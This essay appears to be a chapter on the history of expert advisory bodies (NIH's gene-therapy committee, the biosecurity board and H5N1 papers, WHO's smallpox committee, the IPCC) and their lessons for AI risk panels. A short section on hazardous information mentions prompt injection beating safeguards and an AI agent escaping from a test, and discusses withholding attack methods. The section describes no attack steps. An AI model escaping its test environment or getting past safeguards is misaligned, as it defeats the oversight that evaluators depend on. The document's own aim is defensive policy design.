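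A government can end an expert committee even when it uses the committee's advice. *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*, from the advocacy group Public Citizen, describes a committee on hospital infections that had made 540 recommendations since 1991. The government had put 90% of them into its guidelines before it ended the committee. Hilary Babcock, a former member, says doctors are no longer getting updated guidance on *Candida auris*, a deadly drug-resistant fungus.

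A body can also survive after officials stop asking for its advice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consulted its advisory committees on 55% of new drug approvals in 2010 but only 6% in 2021, well before the recent cuts. A designer therefore has to keep the body alive and give somebody a reason to use it.

### How the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee lost its cases

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. In 1974 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which drafted the safety guidelines that NIH published in 1976. Institutions that took NIH money for such research had to follow the guidelines and each create a local biosafety committee.

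The national committee later reviewed every NIH-supported proposal to put altered genes into patients. It was well prepared because a subcommittee had drawn up more than 100 questions for researchers in 1985, three years before the first approval. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research* (2014), no other body in the US system reviewed these proposals in public.

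| Year | Share of gene-transfer proposals chosen for public review |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 100% |
| 2002 | 37% |
| 2012 | 20% |
| After new criteria in 2016 | 1% met the criteria |

The decline began when researchers submitted many similar proposals in the early 1990s and the reviews fell behind. In 1995 NIH agreed that the FDA would take the main responsibility. A year later NIH proposed abolishing the committee, but after public opposition it kept the committee as an adviser without the power to approve research. In 2014 the Institute of Medicine recommended public review only for exceptional cases, and NIH tightened its criteria two years later. If the FDA was still receiving 40 to 60 applications a year, as it was in 2013, reviewing 1% of them would mean roughly one case every two years. In April 2019 NIH ended case reviews, renamed the committee and broadened its subject to emerging biotechnologies.

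Reviewing fewer cases as experience grows can be sensible. If 300 similar trials cause no unexpected serious harm, the true rate is probably below 1%, because a 1% rate would produce no such harm in 300 trials only about 5% of the time. But this reasoning applies only to similar trials and to harms that researchers report. After 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial in 1999, officials discovered that many researchers had been reporting adverse events to the FDA but not to NIH, so the committee's evidence of safety had been incomplete while its workload was shrinking.

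### Whether that was success or decline

The gene therapy researcher James Wilson thought the committee had done its job and that 2018 was the right time to end it, according to Medical Xpress' *Is the end of the recombinant DNA Advisory Committee a good thing?* (2018). Wilson had directed the institute that ran the trial in which Gelsinger died. Gelsinger's father lobbied NIH to keep the reviews.

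Hammond (2020), writing for the advocacy group Third World Network, argues in *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)* that oversight has declined. Local committees, made up mostly of professors from the institution whose work they review, had become the last safeguard for nearly all experiments and could no longer send difficult cases to a national body. Hammond also argues that NIH is captured, because it funds the research it oversees and appoints experts who depend on its grants. In more than 40 years, it had never cut off an institution's funding for breaking the guidelines. This conflict of interest is a good argument for separating the funder from the reviewer, but it also weakens Hammond's defence of the old committee, which NIH appointed too.

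Ending routine case review of gene therapy trials was mostly a success. By 2019 the FDA had licensed several gene therapies and could judge new ones, and NIH (2019) reasonably asked why the field should still face more review than other clinical research. But NIH also stopped updating a public database of more than 1,000 trials, so outsiders lost the easiest way to notice a pattern of accidents. When a body stops reviewing something, it should still keep track of what goes wrong.

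Some commenters on the 2019 change warned that a committee's charter would protect its work less than the guidelines had. NIH replied that charters were the normal place to describe such committees. In 2025 the health department ended the successor committee to cut costs. The committee cost about $420,000 a year, including staff. Members learned of the decision by email in May, according to the Center for Genetics and Society, and at their last meeting the NIH director praised the report they had just finished. The committee's formal status is unclear, because NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)* page lists a charter filed that September.

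An agency can end a committee it created for itself whenever it wants. The commenters were right that a charter is weak protection, but the guidelines would not have protected the committee much better, because NIH can rewrite them too. In August 2026 it proposed replacing them with a policy covering all biological hazards (NIH, 2026).

### The bird flu papers

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity has a stronger legal position because federal law requires it. Its hardest case began in the autumn of 2011. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human flu. Both teams had NIH funding and had submitted papers to leading journals.

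The board recommended in December 2011 that the journals publish the general findings without the details that would let someone recreate the viruses. Its advice was not binding, but the journals delayed publication. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting where the researchers presented unpublished data, and they then revised their papers. The board met again on 29 and 30 March and voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further revision.

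NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and transmissible through the air, so the papers would not enable misuse in the near term. They also expected the data to help countries watch for dangerous mutations, and feared withholding it would damage international cooperation. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's viruses appeared to be about as dangerous as the original strain, which is highly lethal in people. They doubted that existing surveillance could use the data quickly, or that wild viruses would evolve the way the laboratory ones had.

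The two sides disagreed about both what the same manuscript showed and how much risk to accept. Publishing the vote and the minority's reasons let outsiders see this. Akst's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't* reported that the US government accepted the majority's advice on 20 April.

The board had new data and revised papers, so its reversal doesn't prove that it gave in to pressure. But one dissenter, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter to NIH that officials had arranged the March agenda and speakers to produce the result they wanted. NIH denied this, but it could not easily dispel the suspicion because it had paid for the experiments and was also running the review of them.

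The board also saw the papers too late, when the viruses already existed and several people had read the methods. It had no secure channel for giving the details only to the health officials who needed them, so in practice it had to choose between publication and suppression. All 18 voting members, including the dissenters, called for such a channel.

### A board that exists mainly on paper

NIH then removed a key provision from the board's charter in April 2012, which took away the board's power to review research like the H5N1 experiments, according to Pandora Report's *Is the NSABB Still Relevant to Today's Biosecurity Challenges?* (2014). The charter called for two meetings a year, but after November 2012 the board did not meet for almost two years. NIH also cancelled three telephone meetings about weighing the risks and benefits of such experiments, Osterholm told Reuters (2014). NIH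 said it had not needed the board.

In July 2014 NIH emailed 11 of the 23 voting members, the last of the original members, to say it had found their replacements. CIDRAP's *Wholesale roster change coming for US biosecurity board* reports that NIH called this routine rotation, and it had indeed extended their terms several times. David Relman, one of the 11, had "some suspicion" that members' positions had played a part, but no evidence. Paul Keim, a former chair who was also leaving, rejected the idea. Four of the 11 signed a call to limit dangerous flu experiments, but only after the dismissal, so their signatures can't have caused it.

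The routine explanation is plausible, but NIH had created the backlog by not replacing a few members each year. The board's long silence probably did more harm than the dismissals, because it left the government without the board's advice while laboratories were mishandling anthrax and H5N1 and forgotten vials of smallpox virus sat in an FDA building.

The board is in a worse state now. NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* page lists five voting members out of a possible 25. A quorum is a majority of serving members, so three people could hold a valid vote. The last meeting listed was on 21 November 2024. The board's two-year charter dates from April 2024, and the page shows no renewal. Under US law, a committee whose charter has lapsed can't act until the government files a new one. The board's unfinished task is to advise on how AI models and biological datasets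 could help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

A legal mandate thus kept the board in existence on paper but did not keep it working. A mandate does not always protect the members either. Congress founded the National Science Board in 1950 and gave its members staggered six-year terms, but the president dismissed all 22 on 24 April 2026 without explanation, according to Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*. Staggered terms prevent sudden turnover only if nobody can remove members early. A law creating a national AI panel should allow dismissal only for misconduct or neglect, set a deadline for filling empty seats, and let the members call their own meetings.

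### Handling hazardous information

An AI assessment can also be hazardous, even if every source it uses is public. For example, if ten papers each describe one way around a model's safeguards, a table ranking those methods by success rate would save an attacker weeks of work.

Officials rarely need details that would help an attacker. The Safety Report found that prompt injection worked about half the time within ten tries. That figure was enough to show that the safeguards were unreliable, without teaching anyone how to beat them. A panel could divide other findings the same way, separating the results from the methods.

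| Finding | Publish | Restrict |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps novices with dangerous laboratory work | How much their success rate rose, and how certain the estimate is | The prompts, and the steps where help mattered most |
| A safeguard fails | How often it fails, and in what kind of system | The working attack, at least until developers have fixed the flaw |
| An AI agent escapes from a test | The conditions that made the escape possible | Any security hole that remains open |

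The division is not always so clean, because even the news that something is easy can be hazardous. In 2016 WHO's advisory committee on smallpox research heard that Canadian scientists had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by mail. WHO's public report of the meeting said that the work had not required exceptional skill, much money or much time. That could encourage a terrorist, but WHO was right to publish it, because governments needed to know that destroying the last smallpox stocks might no longer put the virus out of reach, and the report gave no recipe.

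A panel should settle these questions when it plans a chapter, before a draft goes to dozens of reviewers. Restricted details should go to very few people. If each reader has a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 33% with 40 readers and 5% with five. The small group should include a security specialist and someone whose job is to argue for publication.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch, and a government or company could use it to hide an embarrassing result. The published report should therefore state that the panel has withheld something, give the general reason and the vote, and set a date for reconsidering, since a dangerous flaw may be harmless within months if developers fix it.

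### Smallpox and synthetic biology

WHO's smallpox committee has lasted because governments still have not settled when to destroy the remaining virus. After smallpox was eradicated, laboratories in Russia and the United States kept the only known stocks. In 1999 WHO's member states agreed to keep these stocks until 2002 at the latest so that scientists could finish essential research, and WHO set up the committee to review that research. Governments have postponed destruction ever since, and they still need the committee to tell them what research requires live virus.

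The same arrangement gives some scientists an interest in identifying more essential research, because destruction would end their work. WHO dealt with this in 2010 by having a separate group of outside experts review the whole research programme. An AI panel has a milder version of the problem, since a finding that AI risk had fallen sharply might reduce its funding. Periodic review by people with nothing to gain from the panel's survival is a good precaution.

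The Convention on Biological Diversity relies on temporary expert groups, whose mandates governments reconsider at conferences held about every two years. One group began work in 2008 under the Cartagena Protocol, the convention's treaty on genetically modified organisms. In 2016 governments took note of its guidance on assessing risks but did not endorse it. They appointed new groups in 2018 and 2022, and in 2024 they welcomed guidance on gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through wild populations.

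The convention's work on synthetic biology has also been stop-and-start. Governments set up an expert group in 2014 and renewed it in 2016 and 2018. In 2022 they asked a new group to do horizon scanning, a systematic search for developments that may matter later. The group chose the use of AI in synthetic biology as one trend to examine. Its mandate lasted only until the next conference, in 2024, where governments created another group with different tasks, including a plan to help countries build expertise.

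Frequent renewal lets governments drop an expert group that has stopped being useful. But much of the value of horizon scanning comes from repeating it, because experts can see from a second scan what the first one missed. If governments renegotiate the task every two years, the experts may never get to compare two scans. A mandate for three scans, with a review after the second, would be better.

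The convention also shows how outsiders can influence an open process. Emails released in 2017 showed that a public relations firm, paid by the Gates Foundation, had recruited scientists who supported gene drive research to take part in the convention's online discussions. The scientists were entitled to contribute, and their arguments may have been sound, but readers could not tell that the firm was coordinating them. In 2018 governments adopted a conflict-of-interest procedure for the expert groups. An AI panel that invites public comments should ask every contributor who paid for or organised the submission.

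### A duty to assess and the money to do it

Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol avoids repeated fights over renewal by requiring governments to carry out an assessment at least every four years. They must convene the expert panels at least a year before each assessment. The article gives the panels one year to report, though in practice they are standing bodies and their full assessments take longer.

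This wording is better than a simple order to write a report, because governments must do the assessing themselves and need the panels' evidence to do it, which guarantees that the report will be read. A country could copy the idea without a treaty. Under the UK's Climate Change Act of 2008, an independent committee reports to Parliament on the country's progress every year, and the government must publish a response by 15 October. A similar law for AI could require ministers to say which findings they accept, what they will do about them, and why they reject the rest.

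The IPCC's trust fund depends on voluntary contributions. When the United States stopped contributing in 2017, French President Emmanuel Macron promised that Europe would cover the gap. Voluntary funding can therefore survive the loss of a large donor if others are willing to make up the difference.

The IPCC also depends on governments that lend it staff. In February 2025 NASA ended a contract that supported the IPCC's working group on mitigation, co-chaired by NASA's chief scientist. In January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC.

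The 2026 budget crisis had a different cause. The IPCC needs its member governments' consensus to adopt a budget as well as donations to fund it, and months of disagreement had become entangled with the dispute over its timetable. Basu reports that the governments approved spending for 2027 only on 4 December 2026, four weeks before the year began. More money would not have solved this, but a rule that continues the old budget for another year when governments can't agree on a new one would have helped. Any AI body that works by consensus should have that rule from the start.

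### The 2010 review of the IPCC

The IPCC received an outside review only after a scandal. In early 2010 it had to withdraw a mistaken date by which it had said Himalayan glaciers would disappear. The UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine how the IPCC worked. The economist Harold Shapiro led the review, which was published that August.

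The reviewers judged the assessment process successful overall but thought its management had not kept up with its size. They found that outside experts had questioned the glacier passage before publication, but that the authors and review editors had not dealt with the comments properly. Review editors are therefore a useful safeguard only if they have the time and authority to insist on an answer.

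| Recommendation | What the IPCC did |
|---|---|
| Create an executive committee, with some independent members, to act between sessions | Created the committee from its own officers, without independent members |
| Appoint an executive director | Kept its existing post of secretary |
| Limit senior leaders to one assessment | Adopted a one-term limit that allows exceptions, and let the sitting chair stay |
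| Adopt a strict conflict-of-interest policy | Adopted a policy in 2011 |
| Strengthen review editors | Revised their guidance |
| Describe uncertainty consistently | Issued new guidance to authors in 2010 |

The IPCC also adopted a procedure for investigating and correcting alleged errors. It made improvements, but it accepted new rules for authors more readily than changes that would have brought outsiders into its management. An AI risk assessment body is likely to treat its own reviewers' recommendations the same way, so it should promise in advance to publish a reason for each one it rejects.

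The InterAcademy Council reviewed the IPCC's procedures but not its science. A Dutch government agency checked the IPCC's regional chapters on climate impacts and found several errors, but none that undermined the main conclusions. An AI panel needs both kinds of check, because a well-run process can still produce a wrong finding. It should also schedule them, since the IPCC had existed for 22 years before its review, and by then critics were using the glacier mistake to attack everything else it had published.

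### How secure the AI assessments are

The United States opposed the UN panel when the General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026. The vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The US representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Two Americans still serve on it, since members don't represent their governments.

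Under the IPCC's consensus rule, two objections could have blocked the appointments. The Assembly can decide by vote, so one hostile government can't abolish the panel or dismiss its members. This is much better protection than US committees have. But the United States can still weaken the panel. It contributes the most to the UN's regular budget, which pays for the panel's support staff, and it hosts most of the companies whose unreleased systems the panel would like to understand. The panel could reduce the funding risk by building a reserve large enough to finish an edition if a major donor leaves. A reserve wouldn't give it access to unreleased systems, so the panel should also keep working directly with American researchers and companies, whatever their government's position.

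The International AI Safety Report has no comparable mandate. It depends on the UK government and the two institutes that run its secretariat. A small group of committed hosts can act quickly, as the report's publication record shows, but a new minister with other priorities could end the series without a vote.

If each host has a 10% chance of withdrawing in any year, a report with one host has a 35% chance of keeping it for ten years. With three hosts, any one of which could carry on alone, the chance that at least one remains after ten years is 72%, even without replacements. If hosts that leave are always replaced within a year, the chance of losing all three in the same year is about 1% over the decade. These figures assume that hosts leave independently. They would be too optimistic if all three hosts were governments and one finding offended them all, so the hosts should include a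 university or science academy as well as states.

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence has the most secure finances of any AI assessment. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz and his wife Mary endowed it in 2014, and it is meant to produce a report every five years for at least a century. The first two appeared on schedule in September 2016 and September 2021, and the third is due in 2026. The 2021 report took most of its structure from a list of standing questions, which should make later editions easier to compare. The study also led to the AI Index, a yearly collection of data on the field.

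The endowment has kept the study going, but no government has to read its reports or respond to them. The schedule is also far too slow to track risk. The 2021 report came out 14 months before ChatGPT, so for several years the study's latest edition predated the systems that officials most wanted to understand.

An endowment could be more useful to an AI panel for preserving its records than for paying for every edition. At a 4% payout, $25 million would provide $1 million a year. That could support a few permanent staff to look after the old data, the members' private estimates, the restricted annexes and working copies of older models. If governments closed the panel and regretted it five years later, its successor could repeat the old measurements instead of starting again.
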